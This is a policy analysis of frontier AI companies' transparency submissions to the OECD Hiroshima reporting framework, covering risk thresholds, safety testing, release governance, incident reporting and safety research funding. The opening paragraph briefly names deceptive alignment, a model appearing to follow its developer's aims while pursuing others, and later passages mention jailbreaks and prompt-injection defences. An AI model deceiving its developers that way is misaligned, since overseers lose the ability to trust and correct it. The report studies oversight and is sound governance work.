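Microsoft tracks three areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Amazon's three areas are nearly the same. Google lists deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developer's aims while pursuing others. Ordinary refusals and filters offer little protection against this, so Google names monitoring instead.

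Google also says it sets an alert threshold for its "early warning evaluations" so that it gets a warning before a model reaches the critical level between two rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold. It also gives the model extra tools during the tests, since users will probably do the same after release. The later version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds Tracked Capability Levels and a separate assessment of inherent risk, meaning risk before safeguards.

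In this scheme, testing can become a shared point of failure. If the tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the company doesn't add stronger filters, closer monitoring or tighter security, and several layers are too weak at once. Amazon tries to prevent this with "maximal capability assessments". Outside specialists also took part in testing its Nova Premier model, with Nemesys Insights working on weapons risks and METR on automated AI research. But readers have to trust that the testers brought out the model's full capabilities.

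The thresholds often lack numbers. Microsoft asks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone who wants to build a weapon, but doesn't say in its submission how much uplift is significant. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires "appropriate" ones. Two careful people could disagree on whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

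Some vagueness is hard to avoid because nobody knows exactly how much more likely an attack is when a model reaches a given test score. A company can still name the test, the score that triggers action and the safeguards that follow, and revise them as it learns more. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can. That is a stronger promise than "appropriate safeguards", but how much it constrains Microsoft depends on who judges whether the mitigation is sufficient.

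### Measured performance

OpenAI, Google and Amazon give no miss rate for any layer in their section 2 answers. OpenAI says it uses metrics such as the frequency of flagged outputs and differences in performance between demographic groups, and refers readers to its system cards and research for some of them. Google puts its test results in technical reports and model cards, its name for system cards. It is reasonable to report these results elsewhere, since a miss rate applies to one model with one set of safeguards, and a company-wide submission would soon be out of date. But readers can't tell from the Hiroshima answers whether the layers work.

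Readers need the documents for current models to learn which safeguards those models have. OpenAI (2026) published a post on critical capabilities and frontier safeguards on 1 September and a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model two days later. The GPT-4o and o1 cards that OpenAI cites in its 2025 submission can't replace these documents because they describe different models with different safeguards.

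A system card can also report extensive testing without evaluating any safeguards. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with some protections removed. Amazon's published evaluation of Nova Premier consists mainly of these tests, which help establish whether the model reached a critical threshold. A result below the threshold explains why the company added no further safeguards, but it doesn't show how well the existing ones work.

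Even a direct figure needs context. Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. If the requests were plain questions from a fixed list, the figure only measures how the model responds to users who make no effort to get around its safeguards. If skilled testers had weeks to find a way around them, the figure is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work. Readers also need to know whether the filters were on during the test and whether the 1% that got through included anything dangerous, because a partial answer to a mild question and a complete set of weapon instructions each count as one failure.

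Comparing companies is harder still, because each uses its own test. Microsoft argued in its 2026 transparency report that the industry can't properly assess progress while every organisation measures risk differently, according to IT Brief Australia. It is working with MLCommons, an industry group for AI benchmarks, to expand a shared test called AILuminate to cover resistance to jailbreaks, performance in several languages and psychosocial risk in chatbots. Google says the first version has more than 24,000 prompts, some hidden so that developers can't train for them, and reports the results as grades. A common test would make overall results easier to compare, though a single grade wouldn't show which layer failed.

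### Security as a reason for withholding detail

OpenAI says it limits what it discloses about incidents to balance transparency against "security and confidentiality obligations", and what it discloses about the sources of its training data to protect trade secrets. The OECD also tells organisations to leave confidential and proprietary information out of their submissions.

There is a strong security argument for withholding details that would help an attacker, such as the exact rules of a filter, the pattern of behaviour that triggers an account review and the layout of the systems that hold the weights. Anyone who knew these details could plan around them, and the company might have to rebuild the safeguard.

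The security argument for withholding information is much weaker for summary results. Knowing how many harmful requests got through the complete system in a test doesn't teach an attacker how to write one that will. Neither does knowing the false-alarm rate, the median time between detection and a ban, or the date of the last outside test. A company might reply that a poor figure would attract attackers, or that results by topic would show them where to look. It could address those concerns by combining topics, giving a range, or waiting until it has fixed the problem.

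Companies already disclose some failures. Microsoft has published findings on two new types of jailbreak that its own experts discovered, and OpenAI has published several reports on malicious uses of its models.

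## Where companies place AI governance in their structure

A company's AI governance determines who decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Question 4a of the first Hiroshima questionnaire asks how an organisation has built AI risk management into its governance and when it updates its policies.

### Four arrangements

Many telecoms and IT services firms handle AI through enterprise risk management. Bogen and colleagues found that these firms put AI under their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. As a group, the firms described a clear hierarchy and good coordination between departments, but wrote little about risks specific to AI, such as those of frontier models.

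OpenAI also uses enterprise risk management for part of its work and reports on it to both executives and the board. Such a system is already in place when a new kind of risk appears, and it reports to senior management. But companies designed these systems mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits, outages and lost revenue, so harm to outsiders can rank low. OpenAI's stated process addresses this by scoring a risk's impact on users and the public as well as on the company.

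Other companies appoint an executive or set up an office for AI. NTT has Co-Chief AI Officers, and SoftBank has its AI Governance Promotion Office. Staff then know where to take a concern, and customers know whom to ask. The title alone doesn't show whether its holder can stop a product or only advise the people launching it. When people share a title, it also matters who decides if they disagree.

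OpenAI reviews major launches one at a time. A group of senior leaders from different parts of the company examines the evidence and advises management, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Anthropic cites its status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' financial interests. This status helps directors who want to give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't specify who reviews a model or oblige directors to reject any particular release. It also no longer sets Anthropic apart, since OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under terms recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control.

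### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide the work of managing risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence:

1. Operating teams build and sell the product, and manage the risks it creates.
2. Risk, legal and compliance specialists set rules, help the operating teams and challenge their judgments.
3. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups do their jobs, and report to the board instead of the managers they audit.

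Suppose a team wants to release a chatbot. Team members test it and fix the problems they find. Risk specialists ask whether the tests were hard enough. Months later, internal auditors check whether anyone answered the specialists' objections before the launch. The board sits above all three groups and relies on the auditors because most of its other information comes from management.

The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, although there is little good evidence on whether it reduces risk. Critics point out that each group may assume another has caught a problem, and that risk specialists may see only what the operating team shows them. The model is still useful for finding which duties a company has left out of its account.

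| Arrangement | Example | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management | Telecoms and IT services firms | Business units own the risks and a central risk team tracks them |
| AI executive or office | NTT, SoftBank | Risk specialists if they set rules and check others' work; closer to an operating team if they also launch products |
| Launch review under a board committee | OpenAI | The review group does the work of risk specialists, and the committee belongs to the board |
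| Legal form | Anthropic | Outside the three lines; it affects what the board may take into account |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about internal audit in their answers. OpenAI mentions internal audits as one occasion for reviewing incident records, and outside auditors examine its security every year. It doesn't say whether any auditor checks how it makes release decisions. Anthropic doesn't mention internal audit in its answer to question 4a.

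### Two answers to question 4a

OpenAI's answer refers to its system cards, Preparedness Framework and online Safety Center. As an example, it says that before it releases a frontier model or makes another significant launch, an "internal cross-functional group of senior company leaders" reviews the safety evaluations and mitigations and makes recommendations to management. This implies that management decides, but OpenAI doesn't say who in management decides or what happens if management rejects the advice.

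The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board "has oversight of the Company's risk management decisions", which could mean reading a summary once a year or approving every launch. A Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft reviews launches "in certain circumstances", but OpenAI doesn't describe those circumstances or state whether the board can block a launch. OpenAI also doesn't say when it updates its policies, only that it "regularly iterates" on them.

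Anthropic's answer to the OECD is two sentences long, followed by a reference to the Responsible Scaling Policy section of its Transparency Hub. Anthropic writes that its status as a public benefit corporation "aligns our corporate governance with our mission", and that it builds frontier models to do safety research and offer useful commercial products. The second sentence explains the company's purpose, which isn't what the OECD asked. The answer itself doesn't mention a committee, an executive, a procedure or a reason for updating a policy.

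Bogen and colleagues suggest several questions that a good answer about risk should cover. Four of them concern the company's structure and are a fair test of the two companies' answers to 4a. However, neither company had seen the questions when it answered, because the study appeared in January 2026, nine months after the two submissions.

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 |
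|---|---|---|
| Are safety teams independent of product teams? | Not stated; the review group is "cross-functional" | Not stated |
| Who decides, and how does a hard case reach them? | A group advises management; no named decision-maker or route for disputes | Not stated |
| Which role acts at which stage? | Senior leaders review before launch; no roles for other stages | Not stated |
| What does the board oversee? | Risk management decisions and, according to a separate answer, security | Not stated |

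OpenAI gives more information, but neither company explains in 4a who can stop a release, which a customer or regulator would probably most want to know. Both had already published more about that elsewhere.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit two months before the company's submission, states that the board committee can delay a release until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns. The submission leaves this out, and confidentiality can't be the reason, since OpenAI had already made it public. Anyone comparing companies by their submissions alone would have underestimated the committee's power.

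The rest of the procedure is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version that the company published on the same day as its submission. For a model with potentially dangerous capabilities, it works like this:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, evidently the unnamed group in 4a, judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first.
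3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff describe the safeguards and the evidence that they work in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing, or stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
5. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

At OpenAI, the CEO decides and the Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. This design makes one person clearly accountable and prevents a committee from blocking a release indefinitely. But the CEO is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and the group's members may have to object to decisions made by the people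 who appointed them.

The main check on the CEO is therefore the board. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. OpenAI doesn't promise that the committee will vote before a launch, or that the CEO will tell it when a decision goes against the group's advice. The power to reverse a decision is much less useful if the committee finds out after the launch. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo harm that users have already done with it or recall weights that others have downloaded.

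Employees provide a smaller check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can then compare the recommendation with what the CEO did and report a suspected breach under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring strengthened the committee's position. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter said its remit covers all kinds of safety and security problems, not only existential dangers. The article's examples include a chatbot whose poor design harms people's mental health. The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, so the committee can consider problems that would never reach it through the procedure above.

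The change also made the committee's chair more independent of the business. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's board must, within a year, have at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. The committee's chair must be one of them.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). According to the group, the nonprofit must approve safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. In a later review (Not For Private Gain, 2026), the group says the most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.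 This goes well beyond a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two, and it means the limits on OpenAI's directors no longer depend only on a policy that the company can rewrite.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new policy repeats only the relevant parts of that framework.

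OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is most specific about legal responsibility. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for further detail on deployment decisions. A regulator can learn from these legal assignments which company to contact, but not who inside OpenAI can stop a launch.

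In some passages of the new policy, OpenAI doesn't state who decides whether to approve a model. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" unless the risk is mitigated further, and if the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved". It is also unclear what the Irish directors would do if they disagreed with the parent company's CEO about a release in Europe.

OpenAI answers the other half of question 4a much better than it did in 2025. It lists the people who can propose changes to the policy, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. It will assess the policy at least every 12 months, and sooner if the law, the models or the safeguards change. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board receive any material update, and OpenAI publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

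### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains most of what the company left out of its submission. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company specialists draft it, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead.

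The two executives normally make their decision before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two executives disagree. Its policy seems to require both to approve, which would give the officer a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks.

One important exception applies when Anthropic argues that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The stronger check is sensible because any company could use this argument to justify almost any release while its rivals do the same. But Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the CEO and the officer do,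 they would be deciding whether their own decision needs approval.

Who decides matters more under the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) than under earlier ones, because the policy now relies much more on executives' judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. In other situations, the executives weigh risks against benefits and explain their reasoning.

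Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model, so it can release a model between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, though Anthropic doesn't define which decisions are relevant.

Version 2.1 of the policy was in force when Anthropic made its April 2025 submission, and six more versions followed by July 2026. Anthropic publishes a list of the changes with a reason for each (Anthropic, 2026). In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Under 4a, Anthropic could have said in a sentence that it updates the policy and publicly explains the changes.

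### Independence from product teams

Neither company shows that its safety staff are independent of the people who build and sell its products. OpenAI doesn't publish rules on who may sit on the Safety Advisory Group, so the group could include leaders with products to launch. Those leaders could help because they know how customers will use a model, but if they outnumber the safety specialists, the group may be reluctant to recommend a delay. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion but isn't required to.

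At Anthropic, one person does several jobs that the three lines model would keep apart. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployment decisions and receives reports of violations. An officer who approved a release has a reason to defend it later. Anthropic partly corrects for this. Staff can report violations anonymously, and they can report them to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A board member must be among the recipients of any complaint about the officer. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports of violations, substantiated or not.

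Anthropic also shares the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, many of whom could notice a false statement or an omission. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The firm could confirm that the CEO and the officer signed a report but not assess whether they should have signed it.

In February 2025, Microsoft identified its decision-makers more clearly than Google did. In that month's version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, Google DeepMind assigned the approval of response plans to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. An outsider couldn't tell which council would handle a given model. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and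 make the final decision. Microsoft also places the framework under internal audit and board oversight, so its published structure includes all three lines of defence. It doesn't report what the auditors examined or found.

### Staff training

The people who make these decisions depend on staff who know the rules and can recognise problems. Question 4b covers whether and how organisations train relevant staff in their governance policies.

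OpenAI describes role-specific training, an introduction for new employees, and a yearly refresher for everyone. It also gives product teams guidance documents that turn policy into practical steps. The introductory training covers security, privacy and acceptable use, which are standard topics at any software company. OpenAI doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework among them. Anthropic gives a shorter but more informative answer on this point. It includes its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in training for all new staff and gives updates at company-wide meetings.

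Neither company reports how long the training takes, how many people complete it, or whether anyone tests what they learned. An engineer who has read a policy may still not know whom to call about an alarming test result the day before a launch. A company could check this by running a practice exercise and timing how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### Incident records and incident sharing

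Questions 4c to 4f cover what organisations tell the public about their policies, how they record incidents, and who they share incident information with. OpenAI describes a process in which staff log the investigation, look for the root cause, list corrective actions and pass the lessons to the teams concerned. Anthropic mostly refers readers to its hub.

Nearly every commitment in OpenAI's answers comes with a condition.

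| What OpenAI does | Condition |
|---|---|
| Logs and tracks incidents | If they are "significant" and someone has reported them |
| Publishes its risk management policies | "Where feasible and appropriate" |
| Writes about incidents and risks in public posts | "Occasionally" |
| Shares information about AI incidents with others | "When appropriate" |
| Makes disclosures to regulators | "where required" |

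Only the last condition refers to a rule made outside the company. For the others, OpenAI decides what is significant, feasible or appropriate, and it doesn't give its criteria. A reader therefore couldn't show that OpenAI had broken any of these commitments. For example, if OpenAI didn't disclose a serious incident, it could say that disclosure wasn't appropriate.

The OECD is partly responsible for OpenAI's wording, because it asks in question 4f whether organisations share information "as appropriate". Some conditions on sharing are also reasonable, since a report could expose an unfixed flaw or a user's private conversation. A company can avoid exposing either and still commit to something definite, such as publishing a summary within 90 days of a fix or reporting the number of serious incidents each year.

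Anthropic's one concrete disclosure about information sharing is that it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The agreement could help one developer warn the others about a new jailbreak within days. It doesn't give customers or the public any information, and Anthropic doesn't say how often members have used it.

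The newer policies make firmer commitments, mostly where a law or a board is involved. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is, contain it, look for the cause and check whether the law requires a report. If it does, OpenAI will report to the authorities by the legal deadline. In 2025, OpenAI listed a written review of the lessons as part of its normal process, but that review now follows "if needed".

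If Anthropic confirms a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy that involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may" also tell the public.

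## What companies disclose about safety research and its funding

Companies need research to learn how to test models and build safeguards, and research takes staff, money and computing power. Section 6 of the first Hiroshima questionnaire deals with this work. In its four questions, the OECD asks

- how an organisation advances "research and investment" in security, safety, fairness, robustness, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and related subjects (6a),
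- how it collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication and provenance (6b),
- whether it takes part in projects and research investments that support AI safety and tools for evaluating risk (6c),
- what research or investment it pursues to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks from AI (6d).

The four questions don't require organisations to disclose any amounts, such as a budget, a number of researchers or a quantity of computing power. This gap is odd because the G7 code calls on organisations to prioritise safety research and investment in mitigation. Readers can't judge from a list of projects whether an organisation favours this work over other uses of the same resources.

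### Programmes, tools and grants

OpenAI writes that it invests "heavily" in internal research. It describes teams that probe models for failures and work on interpretability, bias and misuse, and it links to published examples. It also supports outside researchers through grants, fellowships, academic partnerships and challenge programmes, but names no recipients and gives no sums. For questions 6b and 6c, it refers to an earlier answer about watermarks and content labels. That answer fits 6b but not 6c, where OpenAI could have mentioned the outside testing it describes in section 1. The only sum in the watermarking answer is $2 million for an AI education fund shared with Microsoft.

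Anthropic answers all four questions by referring to its Transparency Hub. For 6a, it lists five sections of the hub, including "Risk Identification" and "Public Benefit Research and Support". Elsewhere in its submission, Anthropic gives safety research as a reason for building frontier models at all, so the amount of that research is one of the most useful facts it could have included.

Google says its recent work covers new capabilities such as AI agents, emerging risks such as cyberattacks, and the ways people misuse generative AI. It has open-sourced its SynthID text watermarking tool so that other developers can mark the output of their own models. Google and its partners in the Frontier Model Forum founded the AI Safety Fund, which gives independent researchers grants to develop new ways to evaluate and red-team frontier models, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Google doesn't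 state how much it contributed to the fund, though it gives sums for education and social benefit projects in section 7.

Microsoft provides the most detail about the research itself. In one project, its researchers and academic partners built a benchmark for prompt injections and identified two promising defences: helping the model distinguish the user's request from outside material, and reminding it not to follow instructions in that material. In another, researchers found features inside a model that influence its refusals, then tested whether strengthening them made the model harder to jailbreak. Readers can look up this work and judge its quality, which they couldn't do from a budget figure.

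Microsoft devotes three paragraphs of the same answer to PromptWizard, an open-source tool that automatically rewrites prompts to improve a model's performance on a task and lower its cost. Microsoft reports testing it on more than 45 tasks. The tool mainly improves performance. Microsoft also mentions its AI Frontiers lab, which works on capability, reliability and efficiency as well as responsible use. If Microsoft reported its total spending on the research in this answer, the figure would include work to make AI more capable.

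Under 6d, NTT describes research on small Japanese language models that need less computing power than models like GPT-4, which lowers costs and environmental impact. It gives nearly the same description in section 7 as an example of the benefits of AI. The research may well reduce energy use, but NTT would also have a commercial reason to do it.

Amazon writes mostly about research at universities and other outside institutions. Its 14 university hubs have funded more than 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021, but Amazon doesn't say how many of these concern safety. Such partnerships continue to grow in number. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The number of partners shows a programme's reach but not how much each university contributes, which might range from a single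 seminar to a full-time team.

### The available figures

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't say in section 6 how much they spend on internal safety work, how many safety researchers they have or how much compute those researchers use. The figures they do give are mostly about outside research. Microsoft's staff figure comes from its answer on training in section 4.

| Company | Figure | Limitation |
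|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $20 million for a three-year programme on fairness in AI | The US National Science Foundation paid an unstated part |
| Amazon | About $1 million for research awards on fairness | No period given |
| Amazon | $5 million for a US government-led AI safety consortium | Compute credits, not cash |
| Amazon | £5 million for the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear whether cash or credits |
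| Microsoft | $20 million for a US pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources | Compute credits, for many kinds of AI research |
| Microsoft | More than 540 people in its "Responsible AI Community" | Includes part-time members and governance staff |
| Google | More than 300 papers on responsible AI | No period or total number of papers |

Adding up Amazon's four sums would overstate its spending. Amazon says in 6a that it "jointly funded" the fairness programme with the National Science Foundation, but in 6c it calls the collaboration "a $20 million investment". Someone who read only 6c could credit Amazon with the whole amount. Amazon also reports the two larger safety contributions as commitments, so it may not have spent that money yet.

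A $1 million compute credit lets a researcher use cloud services with a list price of $1 million. Providing those services probably costs the cloud company less, especially if the machines would otherwise stand idle. Some researchers also never use all their credits, so a company that reports credits should state how much recipients used. Credits can still matter a great deal to a university that can't afford large experiments.

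Microsoft had made 38 grants under the US pilot programme by the time of its submission. The projects range from protein design and agriculture to AI privacy, safety and security. Microsoft doesn't break down the $20 million by subject, so the share for safety is unclear.

Microsoft's staff figure is more informative because it includes a comparison. Its Responsible AI Community had grown by 33% since the 2024 transparency report, to more than 540 people, which implies about 400 before. More than half work on responsible AI full time, and their number rose by 36.7%. The community includes the AI Red Team and researchers, but also staff who oversee compliance with company policy. Microsoft doesn't say how many people belong to each group or how fast its other AI teams grew. If those teams grew faster than the community, responsible AI staff's share of the company's AI workforce fell.

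Companies also count papers, but they don't all count the same kind of work. Google reports more than 300 of its own papers on responsible AI. Amazon reports 283 from the fairness programme that it funded with the National Science Foundation. Microsoft reports more than 300 from a programme that gives academics access to large models, and one of that programme's three goals is faster discovery in the natural sciences. Ranking the three companies by these numbers would be meaningless. Even with a consistent count, a company that published many short papers would rank above one that spent two years on a difficult problem or kept sensitive results private.

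Companies can report comparable figures when the industry has agreed on a measure, as Amazon does for energy efficiency in its answer to 6d. Safety research has no equivalent measure. Amazon reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 for its data centres and cites an industry average of 1.25. Power usage effectiveness is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so 1.15 means that cooling and other overheads add 15% to the energy used for computing. Everyone calculates the ratio in roughly the same way, though it doesn't show whether a data centre's total energy use is rising.

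### Why a single figure is hard to define

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 researchers. Forty work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Another 60 work on security, including protecting model weights, and 150 work on product safety, such as filters and tests for harmful answers. The firm could report a "safety share" of anywhere from 4% to 25%, depending on which groups it includes.

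| What the firm counts as safety research | Researchers | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 40 | 4% |
| Alignment and security | 100 | 10% |
| Alignment, security and product safety | 250 | 25% |

A company could honestly report any of the three percentages, because each definition suits a different question. A company that wanted to look good would choose 25%, and a critic might insist on 4%. Someone worried about losing control of very capable systems would look mainly at alignment, while a parent whose child uses a chatbot would care more about product safety.

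The figure also depends on how the firm counts people who do several jobs. If the 150 product safety researchers spend only a third of their time on safety, they amount to 50 full-time researchers, and the broadest share falls from 25% to 15%. Some work is hard to divide even by hours. Interpretability research may reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but it may also help engineers fix ordinary errors and improve the product.

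The safety share of staff also depends on which total the firm divides by. If a firm has 250 safety researchers among 1,000 research staff and 5,000 employees in all, they make up 25% of the research staff but 5% of the workforce. Shares of staff and compute can also differ widely, because a small alignment team may need to run huge experiments while a large policy team may need hardly any compute.

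These problems don't justify leaving the figure out. Companies could publish several figures and say what each includes, so readers can pick the one that answers their question.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

A usable figure for safety research needs a definition, a denominator, a period and a comparison with the previous year. A hypothetical company might write: "In 2026, 100 of our 1,000 full-time-equivalent research staff worked on alignment or model security. In 2025, the figure was 90 of 800, using the same definition."

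A reader can work out from those two sentences that the number of safety researchers rose by 11% while their share of the research staff fell from 11.25% to 10%. A company that published only the increase would give a much more favourable impression. The words "using the same definition" matter because a company could otherwise raise its figure by moving an existing team into the safety category. If it changed the definition, it should recalculate the earlier year's figure.

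The company could likewise report compute as the percentage of its research compute that safety teams used over the year, without revealing how many chips it owns. When it reports funding, it should separate internal spending from grants, cash from credits, and money already paid from money promised.

Companies already publish this kind of ratio for research in general. NEC, one of the Japanese companies in the first Hiroshima round, says it allocates about 4% of its revenue to research and development. The figure covers all its research, not just AI safety, but readers can multiply it by NEC's published revenue to estimate the amount.

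Spending figures are mainly useful for testing claims about effort, such as "we invest heavily", and for seeing when a company's priorities change. Even a good disclosure of spending wouldn't show whether the research worked, because one company might solve a problem with ten people that another fails to solve with a hundred.

### OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the following four years.

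OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured at the time, over four years, but the pledge was easy to mistake for a promise of 20% of all its future compute. If a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge and acquires another 900 over the next four years, its safety team gets 20 units, or 2% of the eventual total. OpenAI also didn't publish the amount it had secured, a yearly schedule or any plan to report on progress, so outsiders couldn't track what happened.

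Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI published no usage figures to confirm or refute these accounts.

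OpenAI made its Hiroshima submission 11 months later. Its answers in section 6 don't mention the pledge, the team or the compute available to the researchers who continued this work. The OECD's open question on research and investment was an obvious place for OpenAI to explain what had happened to its commitment, but the wording didn't require it to.

### Is investment growing?

One of the OECD's ten findings from the first round of reports is that "Investment in AI safety is growing." As evidence, it says that organisations are dedicating resources to cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation, often through internal research, open-source tools and partnerships. The OECD also said in an earlier summary of the first 19 submissions that organisations were "increasingly investing" in this work, citing internal safety labs and participation in groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

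This evidence shows that many organisations do safety research, but it doesn't show growth, because that would require figures from at least two dates. The 20 reports behind the OECD's conclusion all came from a few months in early 2025, and there was no earlier round to compare them with. Microsoft's staff numbers do support the claim of growth for one company, though they cover much more than research.

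The conclusion that safety spending is growing may still be right, because AI companies expanded so quickly in these years that many probably spent more on safety in absolute terms. But safety's share of research spending can fall at the same time. If a company's safety budget rises from $10 million to $15 million while its total research budget rises from $100 million to $300 million, safety's share falls from 10% to 5%. Describing safety spending only as "growing" leaves out this decline, which matters more than the absolute increase if the risks increase with the amount of AI development.

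In version 2.0 of the OECD's questions, an organisation now ticks the areas in which it advances research and investment, then describes its main initiatives. The OECD suggests mentioning safety teams and research funding but still doesn't request amounts. Its list of areas includes "system performance and outcomes", with accuracy as an example, so a company can tick a box in the safety research section for making its product more accurate.

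In an optional question at the end of section 3 of the new form, the OECD asks organisations for the total staff time and annual expenses of their "compliance activities". The OECD doesn't define which activities count, and the form has no matching question about spending on safety research.

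## How companies report the social benefits of their products

Section 7 of the first Hiroshima questionnaire is about the good that AI can do. The OECD asks organisations about

- research or investment to "maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI" (7a),
- education that helps people understand what advanced AI can and can't do (7b),
- AI projects they prioritise in support of the UN Sustainable Development Goals (7c),
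- work with civil society and community groups on those goals (7d).

The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 aims, from ending poverty to limiting climate change, that UN member states adopted in 2015 and want to reach by 2030.

All four questions end with "Please provide examples". The OECD makes this request nowhere else in the form, not even in 6d, the matching question about social and environmental risks, which is in the section on safety research. A company with many projects will naturally pick the ones that went well, and the OECD doesn't ask about the others.

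### Projects and results

In its summary of the first submissions, the OECD mentions AI diagnosis of tuberculosis, digital literacy programmes and data infrastructure that runs on renewable energy, but doesn't say which organisations reported them. In *How AI supports early disease detection in India*, Google describes a system that looks for early signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Google is working with Apollo Radiology International to introduce it in India, where radiologists are scarce. But Google doesn't mention this project in section 7, so the OECD's example may come from another organisation.

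Readers can trace other projects to particular submissions.

| Project | Reported by | What the company reports | Result for the people it should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood Hub, a flood warning system | Google | Warnings up to seven days ahead, covering 460 million people | Not given |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Google | More than two million researchers have accessed it | Possible future drugs and hardier crops |
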